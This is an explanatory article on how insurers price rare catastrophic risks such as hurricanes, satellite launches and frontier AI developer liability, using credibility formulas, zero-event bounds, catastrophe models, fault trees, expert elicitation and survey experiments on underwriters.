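# How insurers price new catastrophic risks: models, auditors and frontier AI liability

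## Why insurers rely on past losses, and what is missing without them

In an insurance contract, one party pays a fixed premium and the other promises to pay for certain losses if they happen, up to a policy limit. To set the premium, an insurer estimates the expected loss, which is the average annual payout, with each possible payout weighted by its probability. For cars, houses and most business risks, insurers base this estimate on a loss history, the record of past claims, but for some very large risks that record is almost empty. One recent example is the liability of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, for disasters their systems cause. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers already cover some smaller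 AI failures and exclude others.

Several specialists are involved in a large commercial policy. A broker acts for the buyer and takes its application to insurers. At the insurer, an underwriter decides whether to accept the risk, on what terms and at what price, usually starting from an actuary's statistical estimates. An outside auditor may inspect the buyer and report on how well it controls its risks. The insurer then often passes part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, so what reinsurers will accept limits what insurers can sell. A manager at Munich Re, a large reinsurer, explained in Canadian Underwriter's *Four uninsurable cyber risks* that the company regards a cyber risk as insurable if it can measure its own exposure. She said widespread malware, cloud outages and data breaches qualified because Munich Re could quantify a probable maximum loss for them,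 meaning an amount that a year's losses have only a small stated chance, such as 1 in 250, of exceeding.

### The price of a car policy

Americans made 31.6 million personal car insurance claims in 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Claims Volumes Fell to Five-Year Low in 2025 as Emerging Risks Intensify* (2026). With a record that large, an actuary needs only to know how often claims occur (frequency) and what the average claim costs (severity) to begin. Multiplying the two gives the average cost of insuring one vehicle for one year, according to *Auto insurance*, a guide from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

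Collision cover, for example, pays for damage to the policyholder's own car. *2024 Executive Insights* (2024), by the claims-data analysis firm Verisk, gives preliminary figures of 4.5% for claim frequency and $7,155 for the average claim in the year to March 2024. The expected loss is therefore 0.045 × $7,155, or about $322 per car. Verisk also reports a loss ratio (claims paid divided by premiums earned) of 74%, which implies an average premium of roughly $322 / 0.74 = $435. The other $113 has to cover staff, commissions, claims handling and profit.

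The premium also includes a margin for error. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) divides a premium into the expected loss, an expense loading and a safety loading. The safety loading covers both ordinary bad years and the possibility that the insurer has estimated the average loss wrongly. Car insurers can keep the second part small because they find out quickly when they are wrong. In the year to March 2023, their collision loss ratio was 81%. The average claim then rose by 17% in a year, but the loss ratio fell to 74% because fewer drivers claimed and insurers charged more (the same arithmetic puts the earlier premium near $380). Car insurers can also sort drivers and cars into classes. *Collision coverage* (2025), from the Highway Loss Data Institute, shows that the average claim for a small sports car is more than two and a half times the average for all passenger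 vehicles.

Collision cover is first-party insurance, which pays for the policyholder's own loss. Liability insurance, or third-party cover, pays for harm that the policyholder does to somebody else, and is the kind at issue for frontier AI developers. In the same Verisk data, bodily injury liability had a claim frequency of 0.7% and an average claim of $25,118, so these claims are about a sixth as frequent as collision claims and three and a half times as large. They are also harder to predict, which the averages don't show. A wrecked car costs the insurer at most the value of the car, while an injury claim depends on who sues, what the court decides is negligent and how it values the injury, all of which can change after the insurer has sold the policy.

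### How much weight an insurer gives its own data

Few policyholders have enough claims of their own to set their own price, so actuaries blend their record with an outside figure. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Chapter 9 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the standard formula:

estimate = Z × (own average) + (1 − Z) × (outside estimate), with Z = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of years of observation, and Z, the credibility of the record, runs from 0 towards 1. The constant k is how much one policyholder's claims vary by chance from year to year, divided by how much policyholders' true averages differ. When records are noisy, k is large and insurers give more weight to the outside estimate.

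k is very large for rare events. Suppose claims arrive at random at an average rate of m a year (a Poisson process, whose variance equals its mean), and policyholders' true rates vary around m with a standard deviation of m. Then k = m/m² = 1/m. At the collision rate of 0.045, k is about 22, and ten years of one driver's record gets a weight of 10/32, or 31%. For an event that happens on average once in a thousand years, k is 1,000, and ten years of record gets a weight of 1%.

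The same textbook gives an older rule for how many claims an insurer needs before it can ignore outside estimates. It needs about 1,540 for the observed number of claims to fall within 5% of the true average 95% of the time. Car insurers collect that many collision claims from about 34,000 cars in one year. For an event that strikes a given company once a century, collecting that many claims would take about 154,000 company-years.

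With no loss record, n and Z are both zero and the price depends entirely on the outside estimate. Insurers can still price newly licensed drivers, who have no record either, because the outside estimate comes from millions of other drivers' claims. A frontier AI developer has few peers, and they have no catastrophe claims either. The outside estimate then has to come from expert judgement, from comparison with another industry, or from a catastrophe model, which is a simulation that turns possible events into a distribution of insured losses.

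### How little a clean record proves

Years without a disaster are some evidence that disasters are very unlikely, but less than most people expect. If the annual probability is p and the years are independent, the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because ln 0.05 is very close to −3. If the annual probability were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications.

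Suppose six AI developers have each worked for five years without a catastrophe. That makes 30 developer-years, and the 95% upper bound on each developer's annual probability of a catastrophe is about 3/30, or 10% (the exact formula gives 9.5%). Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 developer-years without a catastrophe.

The bound is not a price, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn against using it as a best estimate in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-rays, given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The 3/n rule puts the upper bound at 1.8%, twelve times the known rate for the old agent. Neither that bound nor the observed frequency of zero is a sensible estimate. A doctor who starts out believing that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, and updates that belief on the 167 patients,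 would estimate the risk at 0.022%.

The answer therefore depends on the starting belief, which statisticians call the prior, and it depends heavily on that belief when there have been no events. Winkler and colleagues show that even priors meant to express no opinion give different answers. For a policy that pays $100 million if a developer with the 30-year record above causes a catastrophe, their method can produce very different expected losses, all calculated correctly from the same data. A prior that treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives an annual probability of 1/32 and an expected loss of $3.1 million. Another common "neutral" prior halves that to $1.6 million. An underwriter who started with an annual probability of 1 in 1,000, and held that view as firmly as if it rested on a thousand years of observation, would get about $97,000.

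Using the high figure is not always safe either. Suppose an insurer starts from the 10% bound and gives a discount for a safety measure that halves the risk. On a $100 million policy, it would expect the measure to save $5 million a year. If the true probability is 0.1%, the saving is $50,000. Winkler and colleagues faced a similar problem in medicine when the newborn daughter of one of them became the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. A cautiously high false-positive rate, taken from the 3/n rule, put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while their best estimate put it at 5.3%.

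### Four difficulties that people run together

The usual complaint about new risks, that "there is no data", covers at least four separate problems. For cyber insurance, Pain (2023) lists the shortage of loss data, the human origin of the risk and its interdependencies under separate headings in *Cyber Risk Accumulation*, a report for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body.

The simplest problem is having too few events to estimate a risk. This was the only problem in the case of the contrast agent. The drug stayed the same, so each additional patient added to what doctors knew about it, and with enough time they would have learned how risky it was.

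A changing technology makes the problem worse. Waiting for more data does not help much, because old observations become less relevant as new ones come in. Biener and colleagues note that past cyber losses can mislead if the underlying risk has changed. If only the last two years of AI development resemble the systems now in use, the six developers supply 12 relevant years instead of 30, and the upper bound rises from about 10% to 22%.

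Accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces claims under many policies at once, would remain even if an insurer knew every probability exactly. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit and a 1% annual chance of a full claim. The expected annual loss is $10 million. If the claims are independent, the total will usually be within a few million dollars of that. If a single fault triggers all the claims together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing. For AI, the obvious common cause is a fault in a foundation model, a general model that many companies build products on. Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only truly new insurability problem among the threats they studied. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers cannot readily price "a systemic,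 correlated, aggregated risk". Biener and colleagues examined 994 cyber losses from a database of operational losses and found that only 16.8% were connected with a loss at another firm. That is limited reassurance, because the data cannot include a common failure that has not happened yet.

The last difficulty is the size of the possible loss. US property and casualty insurers held a combined surplus (assets minus liabilities) of $1.24 trillion in early 2026, according to Verisk's *U.S. PC Insurers Post Strong 92.4 Combined Ratio* (2026). That money backs all the hurricanes, car crashes and lawsuits they insure, and each company holds only part of it. A $2 trillion loss would exceed the entire surplus, even if insurers had estimated its probability accurately.

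### Berliner's criteria of insurability

The usual checklist for deciding whether private insurers can take on a risk comes from Baruch Berliner's 1982 book on the limits of insurability. Biener and colleagues applied its nine criteria to cyber risk. For each criterion, the comparison below gives their verdict on cyber risk and the reasons a frontier AI catastrophe fails it.

| Criterion | Requirement | Breached for frontier AI by | Cyber verdict (Biener and colleagues) |
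|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses independent and predictable | Few events, changing technology, accumulation | Problematic |
| Maximum possible loss | Manageable for the insurer | Losses above capital, accumulation | Not problematic |
| Average loss per event | Moderate | Losses above capital | Not problematic |
| Loss exposure | Enough loss events each year | Few events | Not problematic |
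| Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection not excessive | Changing technology | Problematic |
| Premium | Covers the insurer's costs, and buyers can afford it | Few events, through a large safety loading | Increasingly less problematic |
| Cover limits | Acceptable to buyers | Losses above capital | Problematic |
| Public policy | Consistent with society's values | None of the four directly | Less problematic |
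| Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover | None of the four directly | Less problematic |

The first criterion combines independence and predictability, which may be why the two difficulties are hard to tell apart. Leung and colleagues separate them in their shorter list of six criteria, which seems better because more data can make a loss predictable but cannot make it independent.

Insurers use cover limits to keep their maximum possible loss manageable. A $50 million limit would have fully covered 92% of the cyber incidents in Biener and colleagues' sample. By their summary statistics, though, the costliest 5% of incidents account for more than four-fifths of the total cost, and one case of money laundering at a Chinese bank accounts for about a third. A limit therefore leaves the buyer, or the buyer's victims, to bear most of the loss from a catastrophe.

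### What the buyer knows, and what the buyer does

Three further problems concern the buyer's incentives, and they would exist even with a long loss history.

Adverse selection arises when buyers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. Suppose half the developers have a 1% annual chance of a $100 million claim, half have a 3% chance, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. If it charges them all the same price, it needs $2 million a year from each to break even. The careful developers may find that too expensive and leave, and the break-even price then rises to $3 million. Insurers try to prevent this with questionnaires and inspections before they sell. It is less clear how serious the problem is in practice. Biener and colleagues found some evidence that firms buy cyber cover after they suffer an attack, but no empirical support by 2015 for adverse selection itself.

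Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because someone else will pay for the loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that its size depends mainly on the policy limit. The standard remedies he lists are to leave the buyer part of each loss through a deductible, monitor its conduct, make safety practices a condition of cover, and charge riskier buyers more. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he states that it did not fund the article.) The last remedy depends on how well the insurer can tell which buyers are riskier. In theory, insurance could make buyers more or less careful overall. Biener and colleagues review cyber studies, some of which conclude that insured firms invest too little in security, and others that insurance raises such investment because insurers spread good practice.

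A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award, so the threat of damages deters it less. For example, a developer might have $50 billion in assets and a 1% annual chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $500 million. A safety programme that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $2.5 billion but save the developer only $250 million, so a developer considering only its finances would reject it. The limit on what it can lose also weakens demand for insurance, because the developer has little financial reason to buy cover for the $450 billion it could never be made to pay.

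## Building a price from models and expert judgement

Hurricane insurers also have too few past disasters to price from. A stretch of coast can go for decades without a severe storm, so claims from those years are a poor guide to what the next storm will cost. Insurers therefore run thousands of possible storms through a catastrophe model and calculate what they would owe after each one. Frontier AI developers have no equivalent of the weather record, but pricing their liability also requires a set of possible disasters and an estimate of what insurers would owe after each one.

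### From a storm to a claim

The Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013), a guide for underwriters in the London insurance market, divides a catastrophe model into four modules. The exposure module lists each insured property with at least its location and insured value. The hazard module uses one simulated storm's landfall point, direction and peak winds to calculate the wind speed at each property. The vulnerability module converts that wind speed into a damage ratio, the share of the building's value that the storm destroys, using curves based on engineering studies or past storms. The financial module applies deductibles and policy limits to turn damage into claims, then adds the claims up.

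The last step requires the range of possible damage as well as the average. Houses close to each other can suffer very different damage from the same wind, so modellers attach a range of outcomes to each damage ratio, as Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* explains. Suppose a $400,000 house has a $50,000 deductible and the average damage ratio for a storm is 10%. The average damage of $40,000 is below the deductible, so a model that used only the average would show no claim. But if half of such houses are undamaged and half lose 20% of their value, the insurer pays $30,000 on each damaged house, or $15,000 on average across all of them. Similarly, the average loss under a large liability policy can be far below the point where the policy begins to pay, but the insurer should still expect to pay something.

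The model produces an event loss table, which lists every simulated event with the loss it would cause. Multiplying each loss by the event's annual frequency and adding the results gives the expected annual loss. The table also gives an exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing more than any given amount in a year. Insurers read probable maximum losses, such as the 1-in-250-year loss, off this curve. Modellers draw one curve for the year's largest single event and another for the year's total, because several moderate storms can cost as much as a severe one.

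Every insurer that licenses a model runs the same fixed set of events, so the results are comparable across properties and companies. But the set contains few extreme events, and the guide warns that models are always fairly weak for such events.

Modellers must use judgement to choose the frequencies even for hurricanes, which have a record going back to about 1850. Some modellers use the whole record. For its short-term forecasts, the modelling firm AIR used only years when the Atlantic was in the same warm or cold phase as when the guide was written. Its competitor RMS gathered forecasting models from academics and weighted each one by how well it reproduced the previous five years. Each approach is reasonable, but they can produce different prices for the same house.

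### Hurricane Andrew

Karen Clark founded AIR in 1987, but much of the industry ignored its model for the next five years. AIR had about 30 clients when Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992 (Johnson, 2017, *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew*). Other insurers estimated their possible hurricane losses from the premiums they collected, according to Insurance Post's *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*, so an insurer that charged too little would also underestimate how much it could lose. Reinsurers looked at the total value insured in each state, and one broker told Business Insurance that county-level figures would have seemed "crazy granular" (*Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew*, 2022).

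The costliest hurricane before Andrew was Hugo in 1989, which caused $7 billion of losses, according to IA Magazine's *What If Hurricane Andrew Happened Today?*. Many insurers treated that figure as the maximum, but Clark says in Intelligent Insurer's *Karen Clark interview* that her model put the largest possible loss at $60 billion. Four hours after Andrew came ashore, AIR faxed its clients an estimate of about $13 billion, and she recalls that even they did not believe it. In AIR's own anniversary account, Churney and Ma (2012) blame the disbelief on companies' habit of managing risk based on past experience.

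Insured losses came to about $15.5 billion, according to Insurance & Technology. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) cites an official count of at least 11 insolvent insurers and a count by Triple-I, an industry information body, of at least 16 failures over two years. Reinsurers then widely adopted catastrophe models, and primary insurers followed.

Most of this history comes from people who built or sold the models. Their central claim is still easy to check, since AIR's estimate of $13 billion was 16% below the final figure and the supposed maximum was less than half of it. But AIR made its estimate after the storm had arrived, so its success was evidence only that the model could estimate total claims from a given storm. No single hurricane can show whether a model has the right frequency for such storms. *Hurricane Andrew’s Message to Insurers* (Clark, 1992) argued that Andrew was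 neither a freak nor the "Big One". Clark's later company, Karen Clark & Co., complained in PropertyCasualty360's *Are insurers prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016) that insurers had become too comfortable with modelled probable maximum losses, though by then it was promoting an alternative method.

### Substitutes for a record of events

Modellers have since extended catastrophe models to terrorism, which they can't model from weather records. An insurer covering frontier AI liability can list the policies it has sold and their terms, but it has to find another source for estimates of how often incidents will happen and how much damage they will do.

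One option is to build a fault tree, in which an analyst starts from the loss and works backwards through the failures that would have to happen first. Engineers have used this method to estimate the chance of reactor accidents. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of a group of failures if all of them are necessary, or adds them and subtracts the overlap if any one is enough.

An analyst could use a fault tree to estimate the chance of a $300 million claim against a developer after criminals use its model to shut down a payments company. Suppose there is a 50% chance in any year that a capable group tries, a 20% chance that it gets past the model's safeguards, a 10% chance that the developer's monitoring misses the activity, and a 40% chance that the victim's backups fail. Multiplying these gives a 0.4% chance of the claim each year. This assumes that monitoring works just as well when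 the safeguards have failed. If the method that defeats the safeguards also hides the activity, the 10% becomes 100% and the annual chance becomes 4%. The fault tree makes the assumption visible but doesn't show whether it is right.

One way to get those percentages is structured expert elicitation, in which an analyst defines each quantity precisely and asks several experts for a best guess and a range. In some versions, the experts then read each other's reasons and revise their answers. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's version, they also answer test questions whose answers the analyst already knows. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true answer about as often as they should. RMS did something similar when it weighted academic hurricane models by their recent accuracy. Analysts can check hurricane forecasts against new results every season, but they can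 test experts on AI catastrophes only on smaller or more common events. An expert who forecasts those well may be no better than anyone else at forecasting disasters.

The price also depends on how the insurer combines the experts' answers. Suppose three experts put the annual probability of the $300 million claim at 0.05%, 0.4% and 4%. Their simple average is about 1.5%. Their geometric mean, which gives less influence to the highest answer, is about 0.43%. For a policy that would pay $200 million of the claim, the expected annual loss is about $3 million using the simple average and about $0.9 million using the geometric mean. If the insurer thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, it should use the simple average, because its expected payout is then the average of the three expected payouts. Underwriters may also charge more because the experts disagree, an effect researchers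 have tested in experiments.

### Scenarios and near misses

An insurer can learn something from a scenario without assigning it a probability. Suppose it has sold 500 policies with $10 million limits to companies that use AI products, and 300 of those companies depend on the same foundation model. If a faulty update leads to full claims from a third of the 300, the insurer owes $1 billion, which it can compare with its current capital. The Lloyd's Market Association's guide recommends a similar check even for hurricanes, in which insurers keep a plain record of their total exposure and test the model's output against it. Lloyd's also requires the syndicates that underwrite in its market to file a return on non-natural catastrophes.

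*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that an AI scenario should define an event, explain how it spreads from one policy to another, and estimate the loss at levels such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 250. The paper lists several causes that could produce many claims together. One is dependence on a few suppliers. Three companies provide the foundation models behind more than 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing used by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight. A court ruling could also expand the liability of many developers at once, and large numbers of agents could interact in ways that nobody planned.

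They also give reasons not to add up every policy that depends on the same provider. For example, most application developers keep a backup with another provider, which should limit the damage from an outage. A backup would help less with a flaw that harmed customers before anyone noticed it. Trout's employer would gain from a larger AI insurance market, but this part of the report mostly describes what insurers do not know. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents rely on the same few model providers, cloud companies or data sources.

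Near misses are another source of evidence. The analyst takes an incident that ended without much harm, lists what stopped it from getting worse, and estimates how easily each of those could have been different. Andrew, for example, missed central Miami and came ashore to the south. Clark told Insurance Post that a storm of the same strength passing through Miami today would probably cost more than $200 billion. An AIR executive had earlier put the cost of a repeat of the actual event at $57 billion. The estimates come from different years and different firms, so the ratio between them is rough, but a small change of track could clearly have made the loss much larger.

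Near misses help with the shortage of data because they are more common than disasters. Suppose a group of developers reports eight serious incidents in five years, and engineers judge that each had a 1-in-50 chance of becoming a catastrophe. At 1.6 incidents a year, that gives about a 3.2% annual chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the group, even though there has never been one. If each incident's chance was really 1 in 500, the annual chance is about 0.32%. The incident count is observed, so most of the uncertainty is in the engineers' judgement.

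AI has already had near misses. Trout and colleagues describe a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have leaked sensitive customer data. They report that security researchers found most of the documented flaws before anyone exploited them at scale. An analyst could estimate how many companies would have claimed if criminals had found the Agentforce flaw first. Getting reports of near misses is harder. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will volunteer those that could hurt their reputations, and note that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. They conclude that governments will have to require some disclosure.

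### Satellite launches: judgement and a few losses

Launch insurance is a good test of expert judgement because a rocket works or fails within minutes. It also began with very few past events. Schöffski and Wegener, in *Risk Management and Insurance Solutions for Space and Satellite Projects*, counted only about 150 insured space events in ten years, while the technology kept changing. Chaney and Hirano (2019) point out that an insurer often has a few dozen records or fewer for any one model of rocket or satellite.

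*Despite the risks, insuring satellites is a lively business*, a 1981 article in The Christian Science Monitor, describes how satellite insurers lost money in their early years. In 1968 they charged 20% of the insured amount for launches and did not cover the first failure. As launches succeeded, they dropped that condition and gave refunds to buyers who made no claim, until the actual premium reached a low of 6% in 1977. In 1979 the satellite Satcom 3, insured for $77 million, disappeared on its way to its final orbit, and the first quotes afterwards were around 30%. By 1981 insurers had paid out more than $120 million and collected no more than $60 million in premiums.

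The average failure rate over the period was 15%, so a 6% premium covered only two-fifths of the expected loss. Underwriters read too much into a run of successes. An underwriter who started with an estimate of 15%, and gave it as much weight as data from 20 launches, would have needed 30 successes in a row to lower it to 6%.

Brokers responded to early losses by hiring space experts, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Update of the Space and Launch Insurance Industry* (1998), although many underwriters kept to more traditional actuarial methods. Technical review later became normal. Six months to two years before a large satellite launches, underwriters examine the satellite and rocket specifications, study the mission plan, and often question the operator.

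*Estimating Satellite Insurance Liabilities*, by Gould and Linden, shows how actuaries combined this knowledge with the few results they had. Gould and Linden first calculated each rocket's failure rate over five years, ten years and its whole history, and grouped related rockets together. The Delta III then had a failure rate of 100% and the Ariane 5 had one of 25%, because both had lost their maiden flights. They thought these rates were unrealistically high for rockets from respected manufacturers, so they lowered them after talking to underwriters who knew the technology. Finally, they adjusted all the estimates so that together they matched the historical failure rate for all rockets combined, which meant the underwriters' views could change how the risk was divided between rockets but could not lower the total.

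A simple version of the same reasoning shows how much one failure should change the estimate. Suppose engineers expect a new rocket to fail on 10% of launches, and are as confident as if they had seen 2 failures in 20. If the first flight fails, the estimate rises to 3 in 21, or 14%. If the next three flights succeed, it falls to 3 in 24, or 12.5%. The rocket itself has then failed once in four flights, so a price based only on its record would be twice as high.

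This treats every launch as a test of the same rocket, but engineers investigate a failure and fix the cause, so later rockets should be safer than the one that failed. The engineers' initial confidence also needs checking against the record of other new rockets. Chaney and Hirano report that new rockets fail 25% of the time on each of their first two launches, including tests, so an engineer who puts the chance of failure on a first flight at 10% is claiming that the rocket is much safer than usual.

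Insurers have covered rockets that had never flown. In January 1998 they sold the satellite operator PanAmSat a $4 billion package, including eight new launches, at a rate of about 14.5%. Neither the Delta III nor Japan's H-2A had flown by then. The Delta III failed on its first flight later that year and destroyed a PanAmSat satellite. Grouping the launches let insurers charge a rate that depended less on their opinion of any one rocket.

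Insurers did charge more for rockets with worse records. In June 1998 they charged 15–17% for a launch on an Ariane 4, which had succeeded on 96% of its 81 launches, and 25% for a Long March 3B, from a family that had succeeded on 91% of its 54 launches. But the price of insuring a mature rocket fell from 20% in 2003 to 2–3% in 2019, and Chaney and Hirano attribute this mainly to competition from investors who had found few good returns elsewhere. The headline of *Satellite Insurance Rates Driven by Capacity, Not Track Record* makes the same point. After a Vega rocket failed in July 2019 with more than $400 million of cover, the reinsurer Swiss Re announced that it would leave the market. Space insurers then had one of their worst years on record for claims in 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Paying the premium* (2024). A change in price can therefore reflect the money available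 to back policies as well as what insurers have learned about the risk.

AI liability is also harder to price than a launch because the insurer has to estimate both the probability of a claim and its size. Most launch claims are for the full insured value, so the actuary mainly has to estimate the probability.

### Pricing one layer

Insurers usually divide a large risk into layers, each covering part of the loss. For example, a policy might pay up to $200 million once a developer's losses pass $100 million. Suppose modellers and experts have agreed on three possible disasters, at most one of which happens in a year.

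| Loss to the developer | Annual probability | Paid by the layer | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | 1% | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| $300 million | 0.4% | $200 million | $0.8 million |
| $2 billion | 0.1% | $200 million | $0.2 million |

The expected loss is $1.5 million a year. An insurer that charged only this would have far too little money to pay a claim, so it also needs capital. Suppose it sets aside the full $200 million, and investors require 8% a year for putting that money at risk. Their return adds $16 million, which is more than nine-tenths of the resulting price of $17.5 million before expenses (a rate on line of 8.75%).

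The next table shows the price if all the probabilities are ten times higher, as they might be if one assumption of independence in a fault tree were wrong. It also shows the price if the insurer needs only a quarter as much capital.

| Assumption | Expected loss | Capital charge | Price before expenses | Rate on line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $1.5 million | $16 million | $17.5 million | 8.75% |
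| Probabilities ten times higher | $15 million | $16 million | $31 million | 15.5% |
| A quarter of the capital | $1.5 million | $4 million | $5.5 million | 2.75% |
| Both changes | $15 million | $4 million | $19 million | 9.5% |

When the insurer has to hold full capital, a tenfold error in the probabilities less than doubles the price. Cutting the capital by three-quarters reduces the price by more than two-thirds, but it also makes the price much more sensitive to the probabilities, so the same tenfold error multiplies it by about three and a half.

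The amount of capital an insurer must hold affects how much a developer can save by becoming safer. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use tests of AI systems to estimate expected loss. If a test justified halving every probability in the original case, the rate would fall only from 8.75% to 8.375%, a price cut of about 4%. If the insurer held a quarter of the capital, the same test would cut the price by 14%. An insurer that has to hold the full limit can therefore offer only a small discount for good safety practice, even if it can measure that practice perfectly.

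Whether the insurer can hold less capital depends on what else it covers. Suppose it sells this layer to four developers whose disasters are independent, and wants enough capital to pay claims in 249 years out of 250. The chance that the four policies together cost more than $200 million is about 0.07%, so $200 million is enough for all four, or $50 million each, which is the quarter-capital case. If a single fault would hit all four developers at once, the insurer needs $800 million and the price goes back to 8.75%.

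The two assumptions are also linked. If the probabilities are ten times higher, four independent policies need $400 million of capital to meet the same standard, or $100 million each, and the rate is 11.5% instead of the 9.5% in the table. An insurer that underestimates the probabilities will charge too little and hold too little capital.

Satellite insurers have relied heavily on spreading capital across different risks. Chaney and Hirano wrote in 2019 that the market's annual premiums had been smaller than its largest single policy since 2016. Insurers could accept this partly because failed launches are largely unrelated to their losses from storms or car crashes. AI liability may be harder to diversify. Trout and colleagues say that most of insurers' current exposure to AI agents is silent coverage in existing cyber, professional and general liability policies, so a serious AI failure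 could produce claims in several parts of the same insurer.

The policy limit removes one source of uncertainty. The layer pays $200 million whether the worst disaster costs $2 billion or $2 trillion, so its insurer does not have to know which. The developer's 1-in-250 loss is also the same in both cases, at $300 million, because the worst disaster happens less often than once in 250 years. Tail value at risk, the average loss across the worst 0.4% of years, does include that disaster. It is $725 million if the disaster costs $2 billion, and would be far higher if it cost $2 trillion. Anyone who has to pay the losses above the layer needs to know the tail value at risk.

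### Checking the assumptions

Writing the calculation down is useful even when experts have guessed at the inputs. Two underwriters who use the same scenarios should give similar developers similar prices, and if they disagree, they can trace the difference to an assumption. They can also see which questions are worth paying to answer. In the example, finding out whether the four developers share a supplier could change the price far more than modestly better probability estimates. By running the same events through every policy, the insurer would also see how much it could lose at once, which it cannot learn by pricing each policy separately.

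None of this helps with a disaster that nobody listed. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA aims to clarify cat model uncertainties* (2017) includes non-modelled losses among the five main reasons for uncertainty in catastrophe models. An unlisted event with a 0.5% annual chance of using up the whole layer would add $1 million to the expected loss but raise the rate only from 8.75% to 9.25%, because the insurer already holds capital for the full limit. An insurer holding capital for only a quarter of the limit has a bigger problem if the event can affect several developers together, because it justified holding less capital by assuming that developers fail independently.

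Experience can correct some of the listed probabilities, but not the ones for the rarest events. Suppose an insurer is evenly divided on whether the $150 million loss has an annual probability of 1% or 10%. Ten years without such a loss should lower its belief in the 10% figure from 50% to about 28%. If it is evenly divided between 0.1% and 1% for the $2 billion disaster, ten years without one should lower its belief in the 1% figure only to 48%.

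## Experiments on underwriters and auditors

When experts disagree about a probability, an insurer may raise its price because it expects a higher average loss or because it trusts its estimate less. The second increase is called an ambiguity loading, an extra premium for uncertainty about the probability. Researchers have tried to measure it by asking insurance professionals to price the same risk twice, once with a known probability and once with an uncertain one.

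### Pricing with an uncertain probability

*Insurer ambiguity and market failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports three postal surveys of this kind. The first went to 1,165 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society, and 463 sent back valid answers. In one scenario, from Hogarth and Kunreuther's *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (1992), a manufacturer wants a price for a warranty covering 100,000 units of a computer component that costs $100 to repair. In some versions the components fail independently, and in others either all of them fail or none do. The table gives the median premium as a multiple of the expected loss. Each version had only 14 to 22 respondents.

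| Probability of failure | Independent, known | Independent, uncertain | All together, known | All together, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 5 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.05 | 2 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

Uncertainty about the probability raised the price most when the probability was low, as it is for a catastrophe. The versions in which everything fails together are a cleaner test of the effect of uncertainty. When failures are independent, an insurer that dislikes large swings has an ordinary reason to charge more, because not knowing the failure rate makes the total harder to predict. For 100,000 units with a known failure rate of 1%, it can expect between about 940 and 1,060 failures. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, it should expect either about 500 or about 1,500.

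When all the components fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $10 million, whether it knows the probability exactly or only on average. Yet the actuaries' median premium rose from about $122,000 when the probability was known exactly to $1.1 million when it was uncertain. The higher premium would equal the expected loss only if the probability were 11%. Another six actuaries returned the questionnaire saying they would refuse to insure the risk, and all six had received versions with uncertain probabilities.

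The calculations that some actuaries wrote on the form were simple. One multiplied a $100,000 loss by its 35% probability to get $35,000, then multiplied by 1.25 for a "Conf factor" when the probability was uncertain. Another multiplied an expected loss of $1,000 by 100/70. Kunreuther and colleagues treat the 100/70 multiplier as an adjustment for uncertainty, but an insurer aiming for a 70% loss ratio would make the same calculation to cover its expenses.

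The second survey went to underwriters at 190 randomly chosen insurance companies, and 43 of the companies returned 171 questionnaires. Kunreuther and colleagues give the prices for a $1 million loss with a 1% probability, an expected loss of $10,000. Only 23 to 32 underwriters priced this loss in each of three scenarios, which were liability cover for the owner of an underground tank of toxic chemicals that might leak, earthquake damage to a factory, and an unnamed peril. For the tank, the average answer implied a premium of $17,500 when both the probability and the loss were known. The premium rose to $27,000 when experts disagreed widely about the probability, to $24,400 when the loss could be anything from zero to $2 million, and to $32,300 when both were uncertain. Uncertainty about the probability alone added 54% for the tank and the unnamed peril, but only 19% for the earthquake.

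When reinsurers priced a layer of loss with a 0.5% probability, uncertainty about that probability raised their prices by 26% to 69%, depending on the scenario. Only 123 of the 1,390 people contacted gave valid answers. For an unnamed peril with a known probability, their average answer implied a premium about 16% below the expected loss, so at least some of them probably misread the question or answered carelessly.

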